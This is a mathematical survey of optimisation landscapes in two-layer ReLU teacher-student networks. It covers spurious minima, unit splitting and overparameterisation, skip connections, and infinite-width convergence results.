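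For one, two and three anti-aligned units, the leading terms of the loss are 0.297/M, 0.595/M and 0.892/M. Each additional anti-aligned unit therefore raises the loss by about (½ − 2/π²)/M.

A rough calculation explains this number. To cancel the linear error of one anti-aligned unit, the other units must each have a component of about 2/M along that unit's teacher vector. About half of them are active on a typical input, but the number varies by roughly √M/2 between inputs. Their combined correction is therefore off by a fraction of about 1/√M, which gives a loss of 1/(2M). The anti-aligned unit also has a component of 4/(πM) along each of the other teacher vectors, which lowers the loss by 2/(π²M). When several units are anti-aligned, their errors are nearly uncorrelated, so their losses add.

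The table compares the estimates with Huang and colleagues' runs at K = M = 17.

| Anti-aligned units | Share of runs | Copies for each perfect solution | Leading term of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.09% | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 27.52% | 17 | 0.017 |
| 2 | 29.05% | 136 | 0.035 |
| 3 | 18.94% | 680 | 0.052 |
| 4 | 7.55% | 2,380 | not calculated |

The leading terms overestimate the loss at these widths. For M = 6 the formula gives 0.050, twice the true loss. For M = 17 it gives an average of 0.033 for the first three bad families, but Safran and Shamir measured an average of 0.027 over all their stuck runs. The next term in the series shrinks only √M times faster than the leading one, so the estimates improve slowly as M grows.

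The loss levels still help explain why the average loss of Safran and Shamir's stuck runs rose from 0.020 at M = 9 to 0.033 at M = 20, even though the loss at each level falls as M grows. At M = 20, one anti-aligned unit should add about 0.015 or less to the loss, so an average stuck network must have at least two. Wider students end up with more anti-aligned units, which outweighs the smaller loss from each.

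Solutions with three anti-aligned units have 40 times as many copies as solutions with one, but fewer runs end at them. This doesn't support Arjevani and Field's suggestion that the number of copies might indicate how often training reaches each family. Dividing each family's share of runs by its number of copies gives the average size of a basin of attraction. A single perfect solution attracts about eight times as many random starts as a single copy of the k₁ = 1 minimum. Training at M = 17 usually fails because there are so many bad minima, even though each has a smaller basin than a perfect solution.

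The symmetry analysis also found minima in which all the units, or all but one or two, are anti-aligned. When all are, each student vector roughly keeps its teacher vector's component along the sum of all the teacher vectors and reverses the rest. The student vectors then have about the same sum as the teacher vectors, but the loss tends to ½ − 1/π, or about 0.18, as M grows. Huang and colleagues suggest that adding anti-aligned units eventually makes a configuration unstable, but these minima show that this cannot hold all the way up to k₁ = M. Random starts seem to miss these minima. Arjevani and Field report that the usual random starts favour the low-loss families, and say that the reason is not yet understood.

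In a wide network, a flatness test based on the Hessian alone cannot tell a spurious minimum from a perfect one, because both are curved about equally. With trained readout weights, the Hessian has M² + M eigenvalues. For large M, nearly half of them are close to 0.09 and nearly half are close to 0.41, while M + 1 grow in proportion to M. Another M are close to zero, matching the freedom to rescale each unit. Arjevani and Field proved that these values are the same at perfect and spurious minima, up to corrections of order 1/√M.

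The corrections matter for small M and explain why stuck runs first appear at six units. M enters the symmetric equations only as a coefficient, so the equations also make sense when M is not a whole number. Arjevani and Field followed the k₁ = 1 solution down from large M and found that it changes from a minimum to a saddle at about M = 5.71, so at M = 6 it is only just a minimum. The smallest curvature that Safran and Shamir measured at their stuck points fits this, falling from 0.021 at M = 8 to 0.014 at M = 7 and 0.0047 at M = 6.

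## How can one extra unit make a bad minimum unstable?

If a student stuck at the six-unit minimum gets a seventh unit, it can still reproduce the old solution exactly. But that solution may no longer be a minimum, because the extra unit adds directions in which the weights can move, and the loss may fall along one of them.

### Fitting a narrow network inside a wider one

One way to embed the narrow network in a wider one is to add a unit whose weight vector is zero. Its output is zero for every input, so the network's function and loss stay the same. The other way is to split a unit, replacing its vector w by αw and (1−α)w for some α between 0 and 1. For positive α, ReLU(αz) = α ReLU(z), so the two parts' outputs add up to the original unit's output.

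Splitting also keeps the gradient at zero. The gradient for a unit w is E[r(x) · 1(w·x > 0) · x], where r(x) is the residual, the student's output minus the teacher's. For a given r, this depends on the unit's direction but not its length. Both parts point the same way as the original unit, so both also have zero gradient. Every α gives a point with zero gradient, and these points form a line segment along which the loss is constant.

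Fukumizu and Amari (1999), in *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons*, analysed both constructions for smooth, S-shaped activations φ and trained readout weights. In their version of splitting, two units have the same incoming weights w and divide the readout weight a into αa and (1−α)a, where α can be any real number. For squared error, one matrix then decides what kind of point results:

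A = a Σ r(x) φ″(w·x) x xᵀ, summed over the training examples.

Suppose the narrow network is at a minimum with positive curvature in every direction. If A is positive definite, the points with α between 0 and 1 are local minima and the rest of the line consists of saddles. If A is negative definite, the points with α between 0 and 1 are saddles and the rest are local minima. If A has eigenvalues of both signs, the whole line consists of saddles. A new unit with zero incoming weights and a zero readout weight always gives a saddle.

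A line made up partly of minima and partly of saddles can cause a long plateau in training. Fukumizu and Amari describe how noisy gradient descent moves toward the minima, wanders along them at constant loss, and escapes when it reaches the saddles.

### Growing a new unit from zero

With ReLU units and readout weights fixed at 1, a short calculation covers the case of a zero unit. At a local minimum, multiplying all the student's weights by a common factor close to 1 cannot lower the loss, so E[r × student output] = 0. Since r is the student's output minus the teacher's,

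E[r × teacher output] = −E[r²] = −2L.

The teacher's output is a sum of M units, so at least one teacher vector v satisfies E[r ReLU(v·x)] ≤ −2L/M. If v has length 1, adding a small unit εv changes the loss by

ε E[r ReLU(v·x)] + ε²/4,

which is negative for small ε whenever L is positive. A bad minimum therefore always stops being a minimum when the student gains a zero unit. This holds at every student width, and the teacher vectors need not be orthogonal.

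At the six-unit minimum, the average E[r ReLU(v·x)] is −0.034 for v₁, the teacher vector that no student unit copies, and −0.003 for each of the other five. The six values add up to −0.050, or minus twice the loss of 0.025, which agrees with the formula.

### Pulling two halves apart

Splitting needs a finer test, because the gradient at a split point is zero. Move the two parts in opposite directions, to αw + εu and (1−α)w − εu, where u has length 1 and is orthogonal to w. Writing s = w·x and t = u·x, their combined output is

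ReLU(αs + εt) + ReLU((1−α)s − εt).

The two arguments still add up to s. If they have the same sign, the combined output is still ReLU(s), but if they have opposite signs, it exceeds ReLU(s) by the smaller of their absolute values. The signs differ only for inputs close to the hyperplane w·x = 0, where the original unit switches on. Pulling the parts apart therefore adds a thin ridge of output along that hyperplane and never reduces the output.

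For a fixed t, the ridge's cross-section is a triangle in s, with height ε|t| and base ε|t|/(α(1−α)). Its area is ε²t²/(2α(1−α)). The loss changes by E[r × ridge] + ½E[ridge²], and the second term is only of order ε³, because the ridge is both low and narrow. To second order, the change is

ε²/(2α(1−α)) · c(u), where c(u) = E[r(x)(u·x)² | w·x = 0] / (√(2π)|w|).

The factor 1/(√(2π)|w|) is the probability density of w·x at zero. It is always positive, so c(u) has the same sign as the average residual on the hyperplane, weighted by (u·x)². If c(u) is negative, the student's output is too low there on average, and the ridge makes up part of the shortfall. If c(u) is positive for every u orthogonal to w, the output there is already too high on average, so the ridge adds to the excess and pulling the parts apart raises the loss.

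Any small movement of the two parts combines a change in their sum with an opposite movement of the kind just described, and to second order the two effects on the loss add. Changing the sum alone does not lower the loss near the original minimum, so to second order a combined movement can lower it only if the opposite movement does. If the original minimum was strict and c(u) is positive for every u, the split point is still a local minimum, flat only in the direction that shifts length from one part to the other.

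The result agrees with Safran and colleagues' calculation of the matrix of second derivatives at the split point. They find a curvature of (1/α + 1/(1−α)) uᵀH′u along the opposite movement, where H′ is the unit's own block of second derivatives minus half the identity matrix. Multiplying this curvature by ε²/2 gives the expression above, because 1/α + 1/(1−α) = 1/(α(1−α)) and evaluating the Gaussian average gives c(u) = uᵀH′u. The test also matches Fukumizu and Amari's matrix, to which only inputs with w·x = 0 contribute because the second derivative of the ReLU is a spike at zero.

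The next table shows both constructions applied to the six-unit minimum. Each split produces two equal halves, and u is the direction in which the loss falls fastest.

| Change to the six-unit minimum | Overlap of the new unit's direction, or of u, with v₁ | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Add a unit of length ε along v₁ | 1 | −0.034ε |
| Split the anti-aligned unit | 0.64 | −0.18ε² |
| Split one of the other five units | 0.83 | −0.24ε² |

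In each case, a unit moves towards v₁. Splitting a unit that already closely matches its teacher vector works better here than splitting the anti-aligned one. At this minimum, c(u) is negative for all six units and every orthogonal direction u, so splitting any one of them makes the minimum unstable.

That conclusion relies on readout weights fixed at 1. If they are trainable and can take either sign, w can also be split into two units with readout weights of opposite sign, where one vector is longer than w and the other unit subtracts the excess. Moving both vectors by the same small amount then removes output along the hyperplane instead of adding it. At the six-unit minimum this raises the loss, so such a split leaves the bad minimum stable. This is the negative-definite case of Fukumizu and Amari's theorem. The theorem concerns whether these minima exist, but random starts may seldom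 reach them.

### When some split must work

Safran and colleagues proved that a suitable split exists for a class of minima. They assumed Gaussian inputs, orthogonal teacher vectors of length 1, and K at most M. If the lengths of the student vectors at a bad minimum add up to at most M, at least one unit can be split to give a saddle for every α between 0 and 1.

The proof averages uᵀH′u over all directions u. For unit i, the average is

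(1/2π|wᵢ|) · [Σⱼ≠ᵢ |wⱼ| sin θ(wᵢ, wⱼ) − Σⱼ sin θ(wᵢ, vⱼ)].

Let wᵢ be the longest student vector. To make the first sum as large as possible, suppose all the lengths add up to exactly M. The longest is then at least M/K, which is at least 1, so the others add up to at most M − 1. The second sum is at least M − 1, because sin θ ≥ sin²θ = 1 − cos²θ, and the squared cosines of the angles with orthogonal vectors add up to at most 1. The average is therefore at most zero. Safran and colleagues show that it cannot be zero at a bad minimum, so some direction must have negative curvature.

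The condition on the lengths is unproved. The authors could prove in general only that the lengths add up to at most KM, which is a far weaker bound. To test the condition on actual minima, they ran gradient descent 500 times for each K = M from 6 to 100, and another 100 times from starting points whose lengths added up to about 2M². Every minimum they found met the condition, usually with a total slightly below M. The lengths in the six-unit minimum also add up to slightly less than M, at 5.98. Huang and colleagues put the total at roughly M − k₁, which gives 5 here. That is too low, but both figures satisfy the condition.

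The experiment also suggested that splitting works more widely than the theorem guarantees. At every minimum found, every unit had a direction of negative curvature, so splitting any unit would have produced a saddle. However, the experiment covered only minima that gradient descent reached, and its calculations, unlike Safran and Shamir's certificates, used ordinary floating-point arithmetic.

The same proof does not work for a student that already has an extra unit. When K = M + 1, the longest vector might have length only M/(M + 1). The bound on the first sum then exceeds M − 1 by 1/(M + 1), and even this small excess breaks the argument.

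### Why a finite dataset behaves differently

The ridge matters only if some inputs fall on it. A finite dataset usually has no example exactly on the hyperplane w·x = 0, in which case a small enough separation of the two halves doesn't change the network's output on any example. Wu, Şimşek and Ged (2024) proved in *Loss Landscape of Shallow ReLU-like Neural Networks* that splitting a unit into parts with positive factors always preserves a local minimum on finite data, for networks with one output and trained readout weights.

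This is consistent with Safran and colleagues' result, which averages over infinitely many inputs. With a large dataset, the nearest example is very close to the hyperplane, so the halves need to separate only slightly before the ridge reaches that example. The split point is technically a minimum, but its basin can be so small that an ordinary gradient step leaves the basin.

Wu and colleagues found a different way to identify saddles when the data are finite. In a network with one output, they call a hidden unit an "escape neuron" if its readout weight is zero and some small turn of its incoming vector would make its output correlate with the residual. Turning that vector and giving the unit a small readout weight at the same time can lower the loss. A point where training has stalled is a local minimum exactly when it has no escape neurons, so every path that lowers the loss from a saddle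 must change at least one escape neuron.

An extra unit makes a bad minimum unstable only if changing that unit can lower the loss. *Semi-flat minima and saddle points by embedding neural networks to overparameterization* (2019) proves that adding units to a ReLU network that are inactive on every training example turns a minimum into a flat minimum of the wider network, because small changes to those units don't affect the loss. With Gaussian inputs, only a unit with zero weights is inactive on every input, and its weights can always grow.

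Wu and colleagues show how a wide network can run out of usable spare units. They trained a network with 50 hidden units on five examples, starting from weights of about 5 × 10⁻⁶. The network escaped one saddle after about 42,000 steps and another after about 152,000, each time as a group of tiny units grew together. Training then stopped at a local minimum with positive loss, where every remaining small unit was inactive on all five examples. When they started with larger weights, about 9 × 10⁻⁴, in the same directions, more separate groups formed and the loss reached zero.

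### Which symmetric minima disappear

The wider network also has critical points that are not split points. Arjevani and Field followed symmetric solutions in which the added unit has its own weights, and calculated the curvature at these solutions for large M. In their most symmetric family of bad minima, all M units are anti-aligned. With one extra unit, the counterpart of this family is a saddle with M − 1 independent downhill directions, and with two extra units, no such family exists.

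The first extra unit creates only a weak instability. In the large-M limit, the negative curvature is ¼ − (1 + √5)/(4π), or about −0.0075, which is much smaller in magnitude than most of the network's curvatures. Since random starts rarely reach this family, its loss of stability explains little of the improvement in success rates.

The less symmetric family matters more for training. It starts from one anti-aligned unit and remains a minimum with one extra unit but not with two. Symmetry limits which directions can become downhill. Most of the curvatures stay close to 0.09 and 0.41 however many extra units there are, so they cannot turn negative. The curvatures that can turn negative are for changes that differ across the M − 1 ordinary teacher vectors, with increases for some balanced by decreases for others.

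One extra unit lowers the smallest curvature for such changes to 0.023, but all the curvatures remain positive, some only barely, so a second unit is needed to make the minimum unstable. For two extra units, Arjevani and Field examined only the part of the second-derivative matrix that belongs to the last two student units. It has an eigenvalue of about −0.12, repeated M − 2 times. The smallest eigenvalue of a whole symmetric matrix is never above that of such a part, so the full network must also have downhill directions.

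A minimum can become harder to reach before it disappears. Arjevani and Field argue that as a minimum of this kind nears instability, many saddles move toward it and its basin shrinks quickly. An extra unit could therefore make training more likely to succeed even if the minimum remains.

### Testing the old minima in simulation

Huang and colleagues solved for bad minima at K = M and extended some of them with zero units. They then added Gaussian noise to all the weights and ran gradient descent from there with a step size of 0.01, repeating this 20 times for each noise level. The paper gives the length of each run as 1,000 steps in one place and 10,000 in another.

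At K = M, the networks returned to within about 0.001 of the original solution when the noise was small. With one or more extra units, they moved away even after very small disturbances. The calculation for a zero unit predicts this instability for every bad minimum, however many anti-aligned units it has. The test confirms that the original solutions become unstable, but it cannot show whether the wider network has bad minima elsewhere.

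The next table gives Huang and colleagues' breakdown of 10,000 runs from random starts at each student width, for a teacher with 17 units.

| Anti-aligned units | K = 17 | K = 18 | K = 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (global minimum) | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| 1 | 27.52% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0% |

The first extra unit eliminates the runs with one anti-aligned unit and nearly all of those with two, but it is much less effective against those with three. If every bad minimum at K = 18 were an old one with a zero unit added, the K = 18 column would be zero below the first row.

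### How new minima can form

The rows of the table group solutions by their number of anti-aligned units and do not follow a single minimum across widths. At K = 18, the eighteenth unit in the surviving solutions has its own nonzero weights, and the other units adjust to it, because a bad minimum cannot contain a zero unit. Huang and colleagues therefore had to solve a larger set of equations to find these solutions.

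The path down from an unstable old solution can end at a new minimum of this kind. The splitting theorem does not rule this out, because it covers only points made by splitting a unit of a narrower network. Adding another zero unit would destabilise the new minimum too, but the wider network could have new minima of its own. Destabilising the old minima at each step therefore does not guarantee that a wide enough network will have no bad minima, and for some teachers no width is enough to remove them all.

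An extra unit may lower the loss only slightly before descent reaches another local minimum. In Arjevani and Field's family of minima with one special teacher vector, the loss for large M is about 0.297/M at equal width and 0.267/M with one extra unit, a drop of only about a tenth. (The paper prints both coefficients ten times too large; its own formula for the first, ½ − 2/π², gives about 0.297.)

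This family is hard to reconcile with the table. Arjevani and Field's result implies that it still contains minima at M = 17 and K = 18, but no run ended at one, and Huang and colleagues found no stable solution with a single anti-aligned unit when they solved the equations. The minimum's basin might be too small for any of the 10,000 random starts to land in, but that would not explain why Huang and colleagues did not find it by solving the equations. Alternatively, the extra unit might have a negative overlap, in which case they would have counted the solution as having two anti-aligned units.

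A third possibility is that the large-M curvatures are too inaccurate to rely on at M = 17. The smallest is only 0.0044, while the neglected corrections are of order 1/√M, or about 0.24 at M = 17. One could distinguish these explanations by starting the solver from Arjevani and Field's series solution at M = 17 and calculating the curvature at the point it reaches.

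## Can a bad minimum survive any number of extra units?

One extra unit does not remove every bad minimum, even when the teacher vectors are orthonormal (orthogonal and of length 1). Safran and Shamir certified spurious minima at K = M + 1 for M = 8 and for every M from 10 to 19. The smallest of these networks, with M = 8 and K = 9, comes from the only run at that size that got stuck, at a loss of about 0.0206. Seven of its nine units nearly copy one teacher vector each. The other two point away from the remaining teacher vector, v₈.

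| | Overlap with its own teacher vector | Overlap with the others among v₁ to v₇ | Overlap with v₈ | Length | Angle to v₈ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the seven copying units | 0.9841 | −0.0298 | 0.2301 | 1.01 | 76.9° |
| First opposing unit | none | 0.1263 | −0.1890 | 0.38 | 119.5° |
| Second opposing unit | none | 0.0687 | −0.4862 | 0.52 | 159.5° |

This resembles an equal-width solution with one anti-aligned unit, except that two units 40° apart replace that unit. The overlaps still sum to nearly the right totals, 0.94 for v₈ and 1.00 for each of the other teacher vectors.

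The example supports the idea that Huang and colleagues counted the minima in Arjevani and Field's family with one special teacher vector as having two anti-aligned units, which would resolve the puzzle about that family. The M = 8 network has the family's symmetry, and both of its opposing units have negative overlaps. The curvatures also fit, since the smallest curvature at Safran and Shamir's stuck points falls from 0.0059 at M = 8 to 0.0054 at M = 12, and Arjevani and Field calculated 0.0044 for large M. The average loss of the stuck runs jumps from 0.016 at M = 12 to 0.038 at M = 13, so by then most of them were probably ending at another kind of minimum.

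A second extra unit makes the M = 8 minimum unstable. Adding a zero unit always creates a direction in which the loss falls, and so does splitting any of the nine units. For eight of them, the splitting test on the weights above shows that the loss falls whichever way the two halves separate. For the unit at 159.5°, the loss falls only if the halves separate roughly within the plane that contains v₈ and the other opposing unit.

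Safran and Shamir found no stuck runs at K ≥ M + 2 and conjectured that a student sufficiently wider than its teacher has no bad minima. They stated the conjecture for any set of teacher vectors, although all their runs used orthonormal ones.

### A teacher with bad minima at every width

Zimmermann and colleagues proved that, for one particular teacher, the population loss has a spurious minimum at every student width from three upwards. The teacher has two-dimensional inputs and three units of length 1, at angles of 0°, 150° and 240°. The proof was checked in the formal language Lean. The result covers both trained readout weights and readout weights fixed at 1, because a ReLU unit with a positive readout weight computes the same function as a longer or shorter unit with readout weight 1.

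At K = 3, each student unit points almost directly away from one of the teacher vectors.

| Teacher vector | Opposite direction | Nearest student unit | Length of that unit | Splitting test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 180° | 190.1° | 1.39 | −0.64 |
| 150° | 330° | 319.9° | 1.00 | −0.30 |
| 240° | 60° | 65.4° | 0.60 | +0.22 |

The student compensates in the same way as in the six-unit example. Its vectors add up to (−0.35, −0.34), close to the teacher's total of (−0.37, −0.37). The loss is about 0.0042, compared with 0.25 for a student that always outputs the best constant.

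Zimmermann and colleagues adapted Safran and Shamir's certificate to prove that a minimum exists here. They showed that the loss curves upwards in every direction throughout a small box around the candidate point, and that the gradient at the centre is tiny. Together these facts imply that the box contains exactly one minimum, and that it is strict. They could show that its loss is positive without a numerical bound, because the teacher's output has a kink where its 0° unit switches on and no student in the box has a kink in the same place, so the two functions cannot be equal.

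The last column of the table explains how the minimum survives widening. Let e(γ) be the vector of length 1 at angle γ, let r be the student's output minus the teacher's, and define

F(γ) = 2π E[r(x) ReLU(e(γ)·x)].

F(γ) is proportional to the rate at which the loss changes when a small unit grows in the direction γ. At a minimum, F and its slope are zero at every student unit. In two dimensions, the splitting test uses the second derivative F″ at a unit instead of all the values c(u). A negative F″ again means that the loss falls when the unit's halves turn away from each other.

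Splitting either of the first two units would create a saddle, but the third can be split into any number of parts without creating one. If the parts move slightly apart, we can merge them into one unit with their total length and their average angle, weighted by length. F curves upwards around 65.4°, so its weighted average over the separate parts is at least its value at the average angle, and merging them cannot raise the loss. The merged student has three units and lies close to the strict minimum, so its loss is at least the loss at that minimum. The student with separate parts therefore cannot have a lower loss than the minimum.

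For K above 3, the construction splits the third unit into K − 2 parts. The minimum is then flat, because shifting length from one part to another does not change the network's function or loss.

### What extra width still changes

The three-unit student cannot leave its minimum without raising the loss, but wider students can. At K = 4, one half of the split unit can shrink to zero while the other half grows by the same amount, which keeps the loss constant. The zero unit can then grow along the teacher vector at 240°, and the loss initially falls by about 0.015 per unit of added length.

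With six or more student units, such a path leads to a perfect solution. The path first moves all of the split unit's length into one of its parts, which leaves at least three units at zero. The three remaining units are then scaled by 1 − τ while three of the zero units grow as τ times the teacher vectors. This scales the error at every input by 1 − τ, so the loss falls steadily to zero as τ goes from 0 to 1. The loss is constant along the first part of the path, so training might follow it only if it is noisy.

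The theorem rules out Safran and Shamir's conjecture for teachers in general, but not for orthonormal ones, because its construction uses three teacher vectors in a plane, which cannot all be orthogonal to one another. The construction also needs a unit that can be split without producing a saddle, and the known minima for orthonormal teachers seem to lack one. Splitting any unit would produce a saddle at every equal-width minimum that Safran and colleagues examined, and also at the M = 8, K = 9 minimum. Nobody has proved that this holds for all such minima.

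The counterexample probably does not depend on the low input dimension. With more input coordinates, the two halves of the third unit can also separate in directions outside the plane, but the splitting test is positive there too.

How often random starts reach these minima is unknown. Zimmermann and colleagues report no success rates, and there seems to be no published count for this teacher. Sandbrink and colleagues measured success on other teachers with two-dimensional inputs, but their students also had trainable biases. Gradient flow that starts close enough to one of the minima stays near it, so a random start has a nonzero chance of failing at every finite K.

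That chance may shrink quickly as K grows. The constructed minimum requires K − 2 units at 65.4° and exactly one at each of the other two angles, whereas a random start spreads the units around the circle. A shrinking chance would also be compatible with the convergence results for infinitely wide networks. The experiment would take little compute, since the gradient has an exact formula and each student has only 2K weights.

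### How many directions a stuck student can use

In these minima, all the extra units share one direction. Zimmermann and colleagues proved that for two-dimensional inputs, the student's units have at most 2M distinct directions at any point where the gradient is zero and all the readout weights are positive. Some units must therefore share a direction once K exceeds 2M.

The proof follows the function

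W(γ) = Σᵢ |wᵢ| |sin(γ − θᵢ)| − Σⱼ |vⱼ| |sin(γ − βⱼ)|,

which equals (F + F″)/2. Here θᵢ and βⱼ are the student and teacher angles. W consists of pieces of sine waves joined at corners. It bends upwards at each student direction and downwards at each teacher direction, and does the same at their opposites.

Consider the gap between two neighbouring student directions. F and its slope are zero at both ends, and integrating by parts shows that W times any sine wave of the same period has zero integral over the gap. If W changed sign only once, a sine wave that changed sign at the same place would give a nonzero integral. W must therefore either change sign at least twice in the gap or be zero throughout. (Gaps wider than 180° need a small adjustment.)

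If W changes sign at least twice, a stretch where it is positive ends inside the gap. To return to zero, W must bend downwards somewhere in that stretch, at a teacher direction or the opposite of one. If W is zero throughout the gap, the student direction at the start of the gap must itself be a teacher direction or the opposite of one, because a teacher unit has to cancel the upward bend there. Each gap therefore corresponds to a different one of these 2M directions, which limits the number of gaps and so the number of student directions.

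The bound is exact for every odd M from 3 upwards. If the teacher vectors have length 2 and point to the corners of a regular polygon with M sides, a student matches the teacher exactly when its vectors have length 1 and point both to the corners and in the opposite directions. This student uses 2M directions.

For two-dimensional inputs, the bound limits the new minima that widening can create. If a student with more than 2M units is at a bad minimum, merging the units that share a direction gives a positive-loss minimum of a student with at most 2M units. Every bad minimum at K above 2M is therefore a bad minimum of a narrower student with some units split. Once K reaches 3M, merging leaves at least M units free, so a path along which the loss never rises leads from every bad minimum to a perfect solution.

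### Adding a linear connection

Zimmermann and colleagues added a linear skip connection, a trainable term b·x directly from the input to the output, which removes minima that extra width alone cannot. Their theorem assumes Gaussian inputs, no biases, K ≥ M, and a teacher whose readout weights are positive and whose vectors all lie in one plane. Under these conditions, every local minimum with no negative student readout weights has zero loss. The inputs can have any number of dimensions, because the paper also proves that the student's active units at such a minimum lie in the space spanned by the teacher vectors. The theorem does not exclude bad minima with negative student readout weights.

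The connection takes over the linear part of the problem. With readout weights absorbed into the vectors, the loss without a skip is

L = L_abs + ⅛ |Σᵢ wᵢ − Σⱼ vⱼ|²,

where L_abs is the loss that the same student and teacher would have with |z|/2 in place of the ReLU. A trained b can cancel the second term for any student vectors, which leaves only L_abs.

In the three-unit example, the second term contributes only about 0.0001 to the loss of 0.0042, but it holds the student in place because the units cannot move to the exact opposites of the teacher vectors without changing the sum. With the skip connection, those opposites are a perfect solution, since ReLU(−v·x) = ReLU(v·x) − v·x.

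The proof shows that when K is above M, every unit at a bad minimum would fail the splitting test. Reversing the vector of an absolute-value unit doesn't change the unit, so only the line through the vector matters. In the gap between neighbouring student lines, F satisfies the equation for a thin elastic ring under point forces, and both F and its slope are zero at each end. If a teacher line lies in the gap, its force makes F negative inside the gap and F″ negative at both ends. Otherwise, F is zero throughout the gap.

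F″ is continuous, so either every gap between neighboring student lines contains a teacher line or none does. At a bad minimum, every gap must contain one, so F″ is negative at every student line. If two student units shared a line, they could then lower the loss by turning apart, so all K student lines must be different. Each of the gaps between them would need a teacher line, which is impossible with only M teacher lines.

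At K = M, the count no longer gives a contradiction, so the proof needs an explicit downhill direction. The authors used AI-assisted proof search to find the inequality that shows the direction is downhill. They could not turn it into a readable argument, so the complete proof exists only in Lean.

The theorem does not cover orthonormal teachers with three or more units, because their vectors do not lie in a plane. Zimmermann and colleagues conjecture that the planar assumption is unnecessary, but their proof relies on the order of lines around a circle, which has no obvious counterpart in higher dimensions.

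### Wide networks on finite datasets

Bad minima at every width are easier to construct for a finite set of training examples. *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations* shows that a ReLU network with biases and trained readout weights has a minimum with positive training error if its hidden layer is wider than the input and the labels are not a linear function of the inputs plus a constant.

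A bad minimum can survive any number of extra units because biases can move every unit's kink beyond all the examples, which makes the network linear on the data. The network stays linear under small changes to the weights, so the best linear fit is a local minimum. The condition on the labels does not depend on their source, so the result includes labels from a teacher.

Sandbrink and colleagues showed that the population loss has no such trap for their single student unit with a bias, assuming that its readout weight always takes the best value. With infinite Gaussian data, the kink of a unit that starts at a wide angle from the teacher still moves far out, but it later returns, and every run reaches the global minimum.

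Zimmermann and colleagues' positive result therefore only partly carries over to finite data. Under the same conditions on the teacher and student, if the inputs are close enough to Gaussian, any minimum of the skip network that has the lowest loss within a fixed radius has zero training loss. Spurious minima that are lowest only within a smaller neighbourhood may still exist.

Smooth activations do not prevent bad minima either. *Sub-Optimal Local Minima* generalizes the earlier counterexample with sigmoid units and one-dimensional inputs to most smooth activations and to higher input dimensions, provided there are enough examples in general position. A slight change to the labels in that theorem might remove the minimum. The paper therefore also considers sigmoid units with one-dimensional inputs, more than five examples and at least as many hidden units as examples, and shows that the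 labels that produce bad minima fill a region of positive volume. This contradicts a classical claim that such networks have no bad minima.

Venturi, Bandeira and Bruna (2018) proved in *Spurious Valleys in Two-layer Neural Network Optimization Landscapes* that a network with one hidden layer and trained readout weights has no spurious valleys once the number of hidden units, K, is at least the number of examples. A spurious valley is a region of weight space from which every path to a global minimum must climb at some point. Any bad minimum at that width must therefore be flat, with a path to a global minimum that never climbs.

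Venturi and colleagues also show that, for ReLU and sigmoid networks with any K, some distribution of inputs and labels creates spurious valleys whose lowest points are arbitrarily far above the global minimum. But the distribution can depend on K, and its labels need not come from a teacher that the student could copy. A distribution that creates spurious valleys for one student might not create them for a wider one. The three-unit teacher, in contrast, stays the same at every K, although its constructed minimum no longer lies in a spurious valley once K reaches 6.

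Even where spurious valleys exist, random starting points usually lie outside the high ones. Venturi and colleagues proved that, from a random start, there is usually a path to within roughly 1/K of the lowest possible loss along which the loss never rises. Their proof covers ReLU networks with biases and sufficiently regular target functions. The path changes only the readout weights, so the guarantee does not apply when these are fixed at 1.

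## How wide must the student be for guaranteed success?

No theorem guarantees that a ReLU student trained by plain gradient descent will succeed at a practical width. The existing proofs either let K go to infinity or require an extremely large number of units, whereas two extra units were nearly always enough in the experiments with orthonormal teachers. Networks that square each unit's input need far fewer units, and with infinite data they have no bad minima even at K = M.

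### Infinitely many units

Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, proved that gradient flow reaches a global minimum in the limit of infinite width, under some conditions. They describe a wide student by the distribution of its units over weight vectors. The output is an average over this distribution, and the squared error is a convex function of the output, so the loss is convex in the distribution. If training could change the distribution freely, it could not get stuck. But gradient descent only moves existing units and cannot create one in a direction where there are none.

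The function F from the three-unit example measures how the loss responds to a small new unit in each direction. Training stops when F and its slope are zero at every existing unit, but at a global minimum F must also be at least zero in every empty direction. Every bad stationary point therefore has an empty direction where F is negative, and a small unit placed there would grow.

If the initial units cover every direction, they continue to do so throughout training. Units that start close together move almost together, so a sphere of units can deform but cannot tear. In Chizat and Bach's version of the network, units also never shrink to zero in finite time, so the deformed sphere always surrounds the origin. If the distribution comes close to a bad stationary point, some units therefore lie where F is negative. These units grow at a rate proportional to their size and move the distribution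 away from that point.

The theorem assumes that the flow converges to some distribution, which Chizat and Bach could not prove in general, and it needs a technical smoothness condition. For ReLU units they also replaced each weight θ with θ|θ|, because the gradient in the usual form has jumps. The network can still compute the same functions, but training follows a different path. Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018) studied the same limit with noise added to the training and proved a quantitative result, though only for reaching an approximate minimum.

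The theorem gives no finite width because its starting condition holds only in the limit of infinitely many units. Any finite set of units leaves gaps between directions, and the proof does not bound how small the gaps must be. Placing a unit within a small angle δ of every direction takes roughly (1/δ)^(d−1) units, a number that grows exponentially with the input dimension d.

In practice, training seems to need far fewer hidden units than the guarantees require. In Chizat and Bach's runs with two-dimensional Gaussian inputs and a teacher with M = 4, a student with 5 units fails, while students with 10 and 100 units succeed. Each is a single illustration, so the results don't give success rates.

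### Why bad minima at every finite width are still possible

The three-unit teacher has a bad minimum at every K from three upwards. At that minimum, F is negative at 240°, where the student has no unit. A finite student can stay at the minimum indefinitely, but an infinite one that started with units in every direction would still have some near 240°, and they would grow.

If the theorem's conditions hold for this teacher, the share of random starts that end above any fixed positive loss must tend to zero as K grows. The share that starts in the basin of the bad minimum must therefore also tend to zero, but the theorem does not determine how quickly.

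That conclusion also depends on the scale of the starting weights. In the theorem, each unit's contribution to the output shrinks as 1/K, so the total stays bounded. In the experiments that counted stuck runs, each student vector had a starting length of about 1 at every width, so the total length grew with K. The theorem does not cover wide students that start this way.

### Squaring the inputs removes the problem

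The problem is much simpler if each unit outputs (w·x)² instead of ReLU(w·x). The student's output, the average over its K units, is then xᵀAx, where A = WWᵀ/K and the columns of W are the student's weight vectors. The teacher has a matrix A* of the same kind. The squared error is convex in A for any set of training examples.

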